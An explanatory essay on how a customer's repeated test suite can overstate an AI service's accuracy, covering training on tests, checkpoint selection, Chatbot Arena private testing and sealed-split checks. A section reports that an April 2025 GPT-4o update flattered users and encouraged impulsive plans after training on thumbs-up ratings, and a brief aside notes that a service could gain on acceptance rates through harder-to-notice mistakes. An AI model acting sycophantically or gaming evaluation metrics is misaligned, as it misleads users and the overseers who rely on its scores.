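To follow how training on test cases could do harm, it helps to look at a single training step. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training on a test case subtracts η∇L_test from the weights, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on an untested case changes by about

change in L_untested ≈ −η (∇L_untested · ∇L_test)

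The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the products. If the result is positive, the two cases need similar changes to the weights, so training on the test also helps the untested case. If it is negative, a training step that improves the model's result on the test makes its result on the untested case worse. If it is close to zero, the step has little effect on the untested case.

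A model with two weights can show the harmful version. It predicts w·x, the sum of each weight times its input, and starts with w = (1, 0). The tested case has inputs (1, 1) and a correct answer of 0. The untested case has inputs (1, 0) and a correct answer of 1, which the model already gets right. The provider trains only on the tested case, with a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.25.

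| Training steps | Weights | Error on the tested case | Error on the untested case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.625, −0.375) | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Limit | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

A nightly report on the tested case would show its error halving with every step, while the model's answer to an untested case, which used to be right, becomes wrong. This happens because both inputs of the tested case equal 1, so each step lowers both weights by the same amount, and the untested case depends on the first weight.

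The rule is only an approximation because the training steps are not infinitely small. At the first step, the untested error is zero, so its gradient is zero and the rule predicts no change, but the loss rises slightly. At the second step, the rule predicts a rise of 0.031 and the actual rise is 0.039.

This damage was avoidable, because the weights (1, −1) get both cases exactly right. The model doesn't reach them because nothing in its training data keeps the first weight from changing. If the provider trains on both cases equally, the untested error rises to about 0.29 after six steps and then falls back toward zero. A real model has millions or billions of weights and usually has far more ways to fit both cases, but it still needs training data, or some other constraint, to guide it to one of them.

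### Damage from repetition itself

Repetition can also hurt a model by taking up capacity. For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained language models on text that was 90% unique and 10% a small sample repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform about as well as one half its size.

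A few repeats did little damage, and so did a very large number. The damage was worst in between, at about the point where the models had nearly memorised the repeated text. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this middle range a model can only just memorise the repeated text, and that doing so uses up much of its capacity.

The damage also varied by task. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data, at the worst number of repeats, general performance dropped at most to that of a model 15% smaller. Performance on a test of copying text from earlier in the input dropped to that of a model a third the size. An average over all inputs could hide a loss like that. Reading an invoice involves a lot of copying, though an image-reading service may be built very differently from these text models.

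Newer work suggests that a small amount of repeated text does not harm a model's general ability. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters and inserted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. The models memorised material that appeared often enough, but Wei and colleagues found no decline in general performance.

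The two results are consistent if the harm from repeated text depends on its share of the training data. When a test suite makes up 0.08% of a service's training data, repeating it may raise the model's score on that suite without noticeably damaging anything else. In the earlier example, tests make up 20% of the dedicated model's data, which is within the 3% to 90% range where Hernandez and colleagues found damage. There is little evidence about shares between 0.08% and 3%.

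### Forgetting under continued training

Engineers have long known that a network can lose old skills as it trains on new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have recently studied how much this forgetting depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a correct answer that the trainers supply, while reinforcement learning rewards the better answers among those the model generates.

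A model seems to forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), researchers trained an image-and-text model on seven datasets in turn, and reinforcement learning preserved more of its accuracy on the earlier tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same result across several language models and tasks. It proposes that this happens because reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already tends to give.

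*RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training, even when both reached the same performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting could be predicted from how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured by KL divergence. If a model originally gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, a shift to 60% and 40% produces a divergence of 0.02, while a shift to 90% and 10% produces 0.51. Supervised training on answers built to keep the divergence small caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that how far the answers move matters more than the training method.

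A provider can measure this divergence without keeping data from the older tasks, but a customer who receives only the answers usually can't. If the pattern holds for repeated tests, training the service until it is nearly certain of 400 memorised answers would be riskier than making those answers slightly more likely.

That step is speculative, because these experiments trained models on whole new tasks, while the wholesaler's tests belong to a task the service already performs. Still, the findings give some reason to expect risks to differ between providers, because an invoice service that trains on typed corrections probably uses supervised learning, while Cursor's system uses reinforcement learning.

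### How large a share of traffic a suite must be

Researchers who study algorithmic collective action ask how many users must coordinate their data to change what a platform learns. They aim to give workers and consumers some influence, but their mathematics also applies to a customer who influences a service by accident.

The basic model has a group that controls a share α of the training data. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) writes the resulting gradient as

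∇L = (1 − α) ∇L_others + α ∇L_group

If the wholesaler sends 400 tests a night to a service that receives a million invoices a day, α is about 0.0004. Averaged over all the data, the suite hardly moves the weights. But the two gradients can differ in size. If the service already reads most ordinary invoices well, they contribute little, and a few difficult test cases can contribute much more than their share.

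Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, tested how small a group can be and still change what a model learns. They used almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform and a language model that tagged each résumé with skills. The group inserted an unusual token into its résumés and gave them a label of its choice, to teach the model to connect the two. With fewer than 100 altered résumés, about a third of one percent of the total, this worked nearly perfectly. When the group could change the text but not the labels, it needed a few hundred.

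Rarity explains why so few were enough. For an ideal classifier, their theory guarantees a success rate of at least

1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

where ξ is the share of everyone else's data that contains the same signal, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly that data favours a different label. If the signal occurs in one of every 10,000 other inputs, a group with 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time even when Δ is 1. It is a small part of all the data but supplies most of the examples containing the signal.

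A test suite may contain such a signal by accident. Suppose all 400 old scans carry a "received" stamp that the wholesaler no longer uses, and the clerks wrote the dates in their answers with the day first. A service trained on those answers could learn to put the day first whenever it finds the stamp. The suite's score would rise, but the service would do no better on this week's unstamped invoices.

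A small group can influence a model without doing much harm elsewhere. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied fans who add a song to their playlists so that a music service will recommend it more. Groups with less than 0.01% of the training data got their song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. Recommendations of other songs were largely preserved. But the fans had to choose the song's position in each playlist carefully, and putting it in the same position every time was largely ineffective. A script that sends the same files every night has no strategy, so the wholesaler should not expect it to influence the model as much as a planned group would.

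Test suites from many customers could together affect the model more than one customer's suite. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the model of collective action to several groups whose altered data enter the same training set, as customers' test suites would. If many wholesalers test with invoices from the same large suppliers, their suites could reinforce one another, while suites with conflicting answers could partly cancel out.

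### Whether fresh data swamps the suite

One objection to this concern is that a busy service receives so much new data that a few hundred tests can't matter, and there is good evidence for it. Bordt and colleagues added test questions to one stretch of a small model's training, then continued training on clean text. After about 12.5 billion more tokens, five times the usual amount of training data for a model that size, the model's advantage on those questions had disappeared, even for questions it had trained on 144 times. In a larger model, training on four copies of each question raised accuracy by 17 points on average, and a fairly short period of further training removed 87% of that gain.

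Other experiments mostly agree. Wei and colleagues found that models memorise a passage less well when the same number of copies is in a larger training set, and that they can forget it once training no longer includes the copies. Schaeffer and colleagues found that longer training on fresh text weakened the effect of their MATH copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a partial exception from a repeat of the forgetting experiment, in which the questions with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage.

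But in most of this work, the copies stopped or their number stayed fixed while the fresh data grew, whereas a nightly suite keeps sending copies. At 400 tests to a million invoices, the tests still make up 0.04% of the log after a year, unless traffic grows or the provider filters them out. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest overfitting on questions that recurred throughout training, as the tests in a nightly suite do. It was stronger even than on questions the model met near the end.

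A service's large size does not guarantee protection either. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to coordinated groups. That result is about groups that plan their changes, and one wholesaler's 400 invoices do become a smaller share of requests as a service grows. But if the provider trains on only a small selection of requests, such as those that customers corrected, the invoices should be compared with the size of that selection, not with the number of daily requests.

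On a large shared service, one customer's tests are unlikely to change the weights enough to make the model worse on other kinds of input, but the model might still memorise cases the customer sends every night. In a model trained mainly for one customer, both effects are plausible.

Fresh data also protects only the skills it exercises. If the wholesaler's suppliers send most of their foreign-currency credit notes in December, and other customers send few, a service that retrains monthly may see almost none for most of the year. A million ordinary invoices a day would do little to stop it from getting worse at those credit notes, and if the test suite contains none, the decline may go unnoticed until December.

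## How choosing releases by test score favours the tests

A provider that keeps all of the wholesaler's test invoices out of training can still favour them when it chooses which checkpoint to release. A simple calculation shows roughly how large this effect can be.

### The luckiest of twenty checkpoints

Suppose a provider has trained 20 checkpoints that are equally good, each reading 90% of all invoices correctly. It runs them on the same 400 test invoices and releases the one with the highest score. On average a checkpoint gets 360 right, but some get a few more by luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that luck, is

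√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points, about six invoices. If the checkpoints make their errors independently, the highest of 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard errors above the average. So the winner's score is inflated by about 2.8 points. It gets about 371 of the test invoices right and still reads only 90% of other invoices correctly.

Inflation of that size would account for more than half of the wholesaler's rise from 92% to 96%. Choosing from 100 checkpoints instead of 20 would raise the inflation only to about 3.8 points. Running the suite again the next night wouldn't reduce it, because the chosen checkpoint would get the same invoices and mostly give the same answers. Increasing the suite to 1,600 invoices would halve it.

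Real checkpoints are not equally good, so choosing the highest score also tends to select a better model. If true accuracy varied among the 20 checkpoints as much as luck makes their scores vary, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner would score about 4 points above the average, and half of that lead would be luck. The provider would be right to choose the winner in that case, but the test score would overstate the winner's accuracy by about 2 points.

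The inflation is also smaller if the checkpoints tend to fail on the same invoices. Checkpoints from one provider usually share most of their training data, so a badly faded scan is likely to defeat them all. Only the invoices that some checkpoints read correctly and others don't can separate the winner from the rest. With a correlation of ρ between any two checkpoints' results, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

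| Correlation between checkpoints | Test invoices that only one of two checkpoints reads correctly | Inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 2.8 points |
| 0.5 | 36 | 2.0 points |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1.3 points |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.6 points |

Mania and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that this kind of similarity is one reason researchers can reuse a test set for years without much harm.

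A recent experiment closely resembles the example of the 20 checkpoints. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate. They picked the version with the highest score on the test set and the version with the highest score on separate validation data, then compared the test scores of the two.

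Picking by test score gave a statistically reliable advantage on every task, sometimes with only three versions to choose from. But on the image tasks, both methods picked the same version in more than 40% of runs. For most of the models in the main results, the average advantage was smaller than the variation between runs with different data splits and random starting points, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

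Fregonara and colleagues conclude that choosing by test score is fairly harmless when everyone does it, which is reasonable for researchers comparing models with one another. But the wholesaler wants to know how many of this week's invoices the service will misread, and an inflated score understates that number. Choosing by test score also gave the largest advantage, relative to the variation between runs, on a language task with a fairly small test set, and 400 invoices is a small test set too.

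### Small changes and complaints

Lucky gains can add up if each new version starts from the last version kept, as it does under the ISTQB syllabus's rule of keeping only the changes that improve the test results. Suppose each change repairs a random tenth of the service's errors and breaks an equal number of correct answers elsewhere, so true accuracy stays at 90%. Each change then repairs about four invoices in the suite and breaks about four, but the numbers vary by chance. Keeping only the changes that raise the score adds about one invoice per attempt at first. After ten attempts the score is up by about nine invoices, or a little over two points, but the service is no more accurate on invoices outside the suite.

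A provider that retrains as often as Cursor, about every five hours, has many chances to select in this way.

Complaints can have a similar effect even if the provider never sees a score. In January, the service misread 32 of the wholesaler's test invoices. If staff report those failures to the provider's support desk, engineers will hear about them but not about similar failures on invoices that nobody checks. Correcting the way the service reads one supplier's dates would help every customer of that supplier, but adding a special rule for one smudged scan would raise the wholesaler's score by a quarter of a point and probably help nobody.

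The wholesaler can also inflate its own score. If its staff try 20 combinations of settings on the 400 invoices and keep the best, they are selecting by test score, as the provider did with its checkpoints. Pinning the model version doesn't prevent this, because the staff can still change the settings.

### How much a pass or fail reveals

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) calculates how large a test set must be if developers keep reusing it and acting on the results. Continuous integration is the practice of running tests automatically whenever a programmer submits a change. In ease.ml/ci, one team supplies the test cases and sets a condition, for example that a new model must be at least two points more accurate than the old one. Another team develops and submits the models. After each test, the developers learn only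 whether the model passed.

Even a pass or fail result lets the developers adapt. They can build on a model that passes and try something different when one fails. Over time, their choices come to depend on these particular test cases.

The calculation is easiest to follow with a condition on a single accuracy, such as "the new model is more than 80% accurate". Let ε be the error that the team will tolerate in the measured accuracy, and δ the probability it will accept of a larger error. For one model that the developers built without any feedback from the tests, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the required number of labelled cases:

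n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05 (five percentage points) and δ = 0.0001, that comes to 1,843 cases.

Now suppose the developers submit H models one after another. Each test has two possible results, so there are 2^H possible histories of passes and failures. Renggli and colleagues assume that the developers' next model depends only on the first model and the results so far. Each history then leads to one particular model, and a test set that can measure all of those possible models accurately is safe whichever history occurs. To achieve this, the calculation divides δ by 2^H, which gives

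n = (H ln 2 − ln δ) / (2ε²)

With the same δ and 32 models (roughly a month of daily submissions), the team needs 6,279 labelled cases for a tolerance ε of five points. For a tolerance of one point it needs 156,955, because dividing ε by five multiplies the number of cases by 25.

If the developers never learned the results, 2,536 cases would be enough for the five-point tolerance. Using a separate test set for each of the 32 models would take about 81,000. Revealing a pass or fail each time needs more cases than withholding the results, but far fewer than replacing the tests after every model.

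By this standard, the wholesaler's 400 invoices are far too few. After 32 rounds of passes and failures, the measured accuracy is guaranteed only to within about 20 points. Developers need even more cases if they see a score rounded to the nearest whole percent instead of a pass or fail. Each test then has 101 possible results instead of two, and by the same reasoning they need about 31,400 cases at the five-point tolerance.

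Renggli and colleagues estimate that two to four engineers could label 30,000 to 60,000 cases in a day, at two seconds per case. Invoices take longer to label. A clerk who needs a minute to type each invoice's supplier, date, tax and total would spend about 105 hours on 6,279 invoices.

The similarity between successive models can reduce this work. If a new model agrees with the old one on 90% of cases, nobody needs to label those cases, because they don't help show which model is better. Renggli and colleagues then need only 2,188 labels per new model to compare the two to within one point. They have some reason to expect such agreement, because five well-known image classifiers from several years of research differed in whether they were right on at most 25% of the images in a standard test.

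ease.ml/ci also has an alarm for a worn-out test set. The system counts how many models it has tested and, when the count reaches the agreed limit, asks for a new set. Developers may then use the old cases as they like, including to tune later models.

In one mode, the alarm also goes off as soon as a model passes. Until then, the developers have seen only failures, so the test set has to allow for only H histories instead of 2^H. The smaller test set of 2,536 cases is then enough for the five-point tolerance, but the team has to supply a new one after every success. This mode suits a release gate (the tests a new checkpoint must pass before it replaces the current one) if few checkpoints pass. A provider that releases a new version every day would need a new test set every day.

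Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight models that a team had submitted, in order, to a competition on recognising emotions in text. They used three versions of a rule that required each new model to be at least two points better than the last. The developers would have wanted the eighth model accepted, but the system kept the seventh under all three versions. That choice is consistent with how the models performed on the competition's test data.

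The guarantee assumes that the developers receive only a pass or a fail, so it no longer holds if test inputs enter training. A service that trains on the wholesaler's invoices receives the documents themselves, perhaps with the right answers. Its next model depends on far more than a list of passes and failures, so counting the possible lists no longer limits what the model can fit. Such a service could memorise all 400 invoices and pass every test for a year without setting off the alarm.

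If only the results leak, the guarantee is probably too cautious. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* that the calculation allows for a developer who is trying to fit the hidden tests. An ordinary provider isn't doing that, and may not know about the wholesaler's suite. They also note that the system can't handle data drift.

### Years of reuse on ImageNet and Kaggle

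*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a deliberate attack that can inflate a test score roughly in proportion to √(i/N), where i is the number of earlier models whose results the attacker has seen and N is the number of test cases. Seeing four times as many results would double the inflation. Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same few test sets for years, so if choosing by test score were as dangerous as this worst case implies, machine learning research should be full of misleading results.

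Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much test scores had been inflated. They built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a decade of published models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

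That sounds like severe overfitting, but the pattern doesn't fit. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the old test sets, so overfitting should have cost them the most accuracy on new images. In fact the better models, which were mostly later ones, lost less. On ImageNet the relationship was approximately

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

so an improvement of 10 points on the old images came with an improvement of about 11 on the new ones. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could almost restore the original scores by using only the easiest of the new images they had collected, and they concluded that the new test sets were simply a little harder.

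Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model. During a competition, teams can submit models repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data. Kaggle uses a separate part only once, to decide the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the rankings from the two parts and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

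These are good reasons to doubt that selection alone would ruin a nightly suite. They apply best to a provider that has a large, varied set of tests and doesn't train on any of them. The wholesaler differs from such a provider in several ways, most of which make it more vulnerable.

The most obvious difference is the size of the test set. Researchers tested ImageNet models on 50,000 images, and at the same accuracy, the chance error in a score from 400 invoices is about 11 times as large. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies also concern choices that people made after seeing scores, not models that had trained on the test cases, so an unchanged ranking on Kaggle is no evidence that a service can safely learn from its own test requests.

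A test set may also be harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues. In ImageNet, for example, a classifier chooses among 1,000 categories. A suite that tests whether a service can tell toxic comments from non-toxic ones has less protection. A suite that tests the reading of invoice totals should have more, since a total could be almost any amount. But having many possible answers only makes it harder to guess the correct ones from scores, and a provider can still choose the checkpoint that had the most luck on the test.

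Kaggle's competitors also knew that hidden data would decide the prize, so fitting the visible part too closely would hurt their chances of winning. A provider faces no such penalty if the wholesaler has only one set of tests and runs all of them every night.

Recht and colleagues collected new images of the same kinds as those in the original tests. Their results suggest that a model with a higher test score will usually also do better on new examples of the kinds tested. The results don't show whether it will do better on kinds of input that the tests left out, such as the foreign-currency credit notes in the earlier example.

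### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating, and AI companies advertise high ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased versions there privately and make only the preferred one public. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models.

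To measure the role of luck, the team entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 17-point gap means the higher-rated model should win about 52% of votes. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1059 and 1097. Both versions had done well in the team's own tests.

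LMArena, the organisation that ran the site, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their ratings don't show a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy ratings gains from the noise even when the copies are equally good.

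The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it but give inconsistent figures, about 100 points for testing 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated ratings varied. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The true advantage for any company is unknown, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' ratings. Most of Singh's team worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and, as the paper discloses, had complained about its treatment there.

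LMArena's best argument is that the inflation fades as new people vote on the released model. Each vote comes from a new comparison, so the luck that helped a model win its private test won't keep helping it. The wholesaler's fixed suite has no such correction because it repeats the same tests. LMArena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions before release, but a rating is marked as preliminary until the public model has received enough fresh votes.

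LMArena also defends private testing as a way to find the version that people like best, and the earlier calculation partly supports this. When versions really differ, choosing the highest-rated one usually improves the product. The leaderboard case is good evidence that large companies have compared many candidates on one test before a release, but it doesn't show that any released model was worse than the ones the company rejected.

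Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on training, which is a separate way for a leaderboard to influence a model. They fine-tuned a Cohere model with seven billion parameters three times, using the same amount of data each time but varying the share from Chatbot Arena. They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check for effects elsewhere.

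| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena prompts but did not improve its general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. The evidence that it harmed general knowledge is weaker. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.1 points with 30% Arena data but by only 0.6 points with 70%, and the team trained one model for each mixture.

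LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so the doubling doesn't show a gain on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's. But that correlation was measured on ordinary models and might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment is probably a better guide to a fixed suite like the wholesaler's than to a website whose prompts keep changing.

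Singh and colleagues found that even on the website, 7.3% of the prompts in their December 2024 sample appeared again word for word in January.

### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a bad version passed the company's release checks.

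OpenAI ran the new version on test prompts covering areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also checked safety, had experienced staff try the model by hand, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The model generally did well on the test prompts, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the staff who tried it said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Managers weighed the good scores against the testers' unease and released the update.

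So a company with far more tests than the wholesaler chose a version that scored well on those tests but did badly on something important they didn't cover. Adding more prompts of the same kinds would not have helped. An average score over many tests can rise while an untested behaviour gets worse, and a release rule based on that score will then favour the worse version.

The A/B test used real people and real requests, so it failed for a different reason. Users can enjoy flattery and rate it highly, so their ratings favoured the behaviour OpenAI should have caught. The wholesaler would have a similar problem if it judged releases by how often its clerks accepted the service's readings, because a new version could score higher by making mistakes that were harder to notice.

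The sycophancy arose in training, however, not through selection. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had combined to produce it, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tended to favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company's tests then failed to stop the release of the combined version. OpenAI's account does not suggest that reusing the tests had made them less informative, or that the model had trained on them.

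OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block a release over doubts about a model's behaviour even when the scores looked good. The new tests should catch the same fault if it returns. The company still depends on people trying the model to notice faults that nobody has thought to test for.

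## How to tell overfitting to the tests from real improvement

In early 2023, ChatGPT's scores rose on a test that researchers had already sent to it, and nobody outside OpenAI could establish why. The test was of stance detection, which means judging whether a short text is for or against something. An earlier team had tried ChatGPT on two public collections of tweets, SemEval 2016 Task 6 and P-Stance, and posted its results on December 30, 2022. For *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) then sent 860 of the SemEval tweets, with the same prompt, to ChatGPT's January 30 and February 13 versions.

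| Topic of the tweets | Earlier study, late 2022 | January 30 version | February 13 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 79.5 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Feminist movement | 68.4 | 83.2 | 75.9 |
| Legalisation of abortion | 58.2 | 72.4 | 65.6 |

These are micro-F scores, a version of the F1 score on a scale from 0 to 100. By January they had risen by 12.46 points on average. Macro-F, which scores the "for" and "against" tweets separately and averages the results, rose by 8.6 points. The February version scored lower than January's but was still above the earlier study, by 6.1 points on micro-F and 1.9 on macro-F. On P-Stance, which the team could test only in February, both scores rose by less than a point.

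The model may have really improved, but it was also reasonable to suspect leakage. OpenAI was updating ChatGPT partly from what users typed, so the earlier study could have put the test tweets into the training data. As far as anyone knew, that study had sent no correct answers, but Aiyappa and colleagues point out that OpenAI's annotators responded to a sample of users' prompts, and their responses could have supplied something close to the right labels.

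The team couldn't choose between the two. OpenAI kept the training data secret and withdrew old versions when it released new ones, so nobody could rerun the first test. The comparison was also rough. In January the team pasted tweet after tweet into the same chat, at about 40 an hour, while in February a program opened a new chat for each tweet. They ran each tweet only once, so they couldn't estimate how much the scores varied by chance. They also weren't sure which of the earlier study's two published scores was micro-F and which was macro-F.

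The earlier team had sent both SemEval and P-Stance to ChatGPT, so P-Stance can't serve as an unexposed control. If leakage alone had raised the SemEval scores, it should probably have raised the P-Stance scores too. Those barely moved, but they started at about 82 and had less room to rise. The study lacked a set of similar tweets that nobody had ever sent to ChatGPT.

### Dividing the cases before the first run

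The wholesaler can make the missing comparison if it prepares before the first test run. Suppose its clerks have typed out the correct values for 800 old invoices. The wholesaler picks 400 of them at random for the nightly suite, and these are the exposed cases. It keeps the other 400, the sealed cases, on its own computer. In June it sends the sealed invoices to the service once, on the same night as an ordinary run of the suite, and compares the two scores.

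The draw has to be random, so that the two groups differ in difficulty only by chance. If a clerk picked the more interesting invoices for the suite, the comparison would be invalid from the start.

Say the service reads 96% of the exposed invoices correctly in June and 91% of the sealed ones. The exposure gap, which is the exposed score minus the sealed score, is 5 percentage points. Its standard error is

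√(0.96 × 0.04 / 400 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 400) ≈ 0.0173

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.4 points, so the gap probably lies between 1.6 and 8.4 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. But the amount of the suite's score that comes from exposure is still uncertain, and could be anywhere from about 6 to about 34 of the 400 invoices.

The suite's score on its first night is worth keeping because the service couldn't yet have learned from the tests. Since the draw was random, that score also estimates what the sealed invoices would have scored in January. If it was 92% and the sealed invoices scored 91% in June, the estimated general change is −1 point, with a margin of about 3.9 points. The suite's four-point rise would then consist of five points of overfitting and a one-point general decline, although a real improvement of nearly three points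 would also fit the data.

Adding sealed invoices would help more than adding exposed ones, because the sealed score of 91% is less certain than the exposed score of 96% from the same number of invoices. Increasing the sealed set from 400 invoices to 1,600, with the same 400 exposed ones, would reduce the margin on the gap from 3.4 points to 2.4. At a minute per invoice, a clerk would need about 20 hours to type the extra 1,200.

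These margins assume that invoices fail independently. Invoices from a supplier that uses an odd layout tend to fail together, so the true margin is wider if a few suppliers account for most of the pool.

The wholesaler can use each sealed invoice in only one comparison. Once the script has sent the invoices, they are in the provider's log, and reusing them in September would mean comparing two exposed groups. The 400 sealed invoices are enough for one comparison with a margin of 3.4 points, or for four comparisons of 100 invoices each with margins of about 5.9 points. A run that crashes halfway still exposes every invoice it sent. It is also better to fix the date of the comparison in advance than to wait for an unusually good night, because a lucky score on the suite widens the gap between the suite and the sealed invoices.

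*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark of questions about computer architecture, uses a similar arrangement. Its maintainers publish most of the questions but keep a representative subset private, and a model must take that hidden test before it can appear on their leaderboard. Anyone who uses a language model to grade answers must run the grader locally or through an API that guarantees never to train on its inputs. These precautions let the maintainers reuse the hidden questions, but a customer whose provider trains on requests has no such protection.

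### When the suite is already running

A team whose test suite has run for a year can no longer divide it at random. The team can still compare how much the results of two groups of tests change over time, but this comparison is less precise and harder to interpret.

Suppose a suite of 400 invoices scores 90% in January and 96% in June. In between, the service has fixed 28 cases and broken 4, a net gain of 24 invoices or 6 points. On each date the wholesaler also sends a fresh random draw of 400 invoices from a sealed pool, and these score 90% in January and 91% in June. The suite has therefore gained 5 points more than the sealed invoices, the same difference as before. The standard error is now

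√[(28 + 4 − 24² / 400) / 400² + 0.90 × 0.10 / 400 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 400] ≈ 0.0249

which gives a margin of about 4.9 points. The true difference could be anywhere from 0.1 to 9.9 points, so the evidence for drift is marginal. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two sealed draws, since they contain different invoices, and the wholesaler has spent 800 sealed cases instead of 400.

The comparison also assumes that, without exposure, both groups would have gained the same number of points. That may well be false, because teams often add cases to a suite after a failure, and those cases are harder than ordinary ones. Suppose the suite starts at 80% and the sealed invoices at 90%, and the provider then releases a model that halves every kind of error. The suite gains 10 points and the sealed invoices gain 5, so the calculation gives 5 points of drift when there is none.

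A team in this position would do better to split its next batch of new cases at random and add only half to the suite. This won't help it judge the past year's results, but its next comparison will be between two groups that started out alike.

### What the exposure gap misses

Training on the tests can produce an exposure gap, but so can choosing checkpoints by test score, writing special rules after complaints, or storing corrections. A clear gap is enough reason to stop trusting the suite's score, but it doesn't prove that the provider trained on the tests.

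Overfitting can also be present when the gap is zero, because gains may spread from the exposed cases to sealed ones that resemble them. In the earlier experiment with MuSR puzzles, most of the gain carried over to unseen items, so comparing the two groups would have revealed only 2.4 points of a 15-point rise. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports a similar effect with a random split like the wholesaler's. Models trained on half of a benchmark also became more confident when answering the other half.

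Such a gain is good news only if the 800 invoices resemble the wholesaler's current work. If they are old, the sealed half is as out of date as the exposed half, and the wholesaler would need to send recent invoices as a third group to find out whether the service now reads those better too.

The gap also can't reveal losses on kinds of input that both halves leave out, such as foreign-currency credit notes.

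Researchers have proposed many other signs of overfitting, some of which can be checked without sealed cases. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sorts detection methods by the access they require. White-box methods require the model's weights, grey-box methods require the probability the model gave to each token, and black-box methods require only the model's answers. The wholesaler receives only a supplier, a date and two amounts, so it is limited to black-box methods and can't use a large part of this research.

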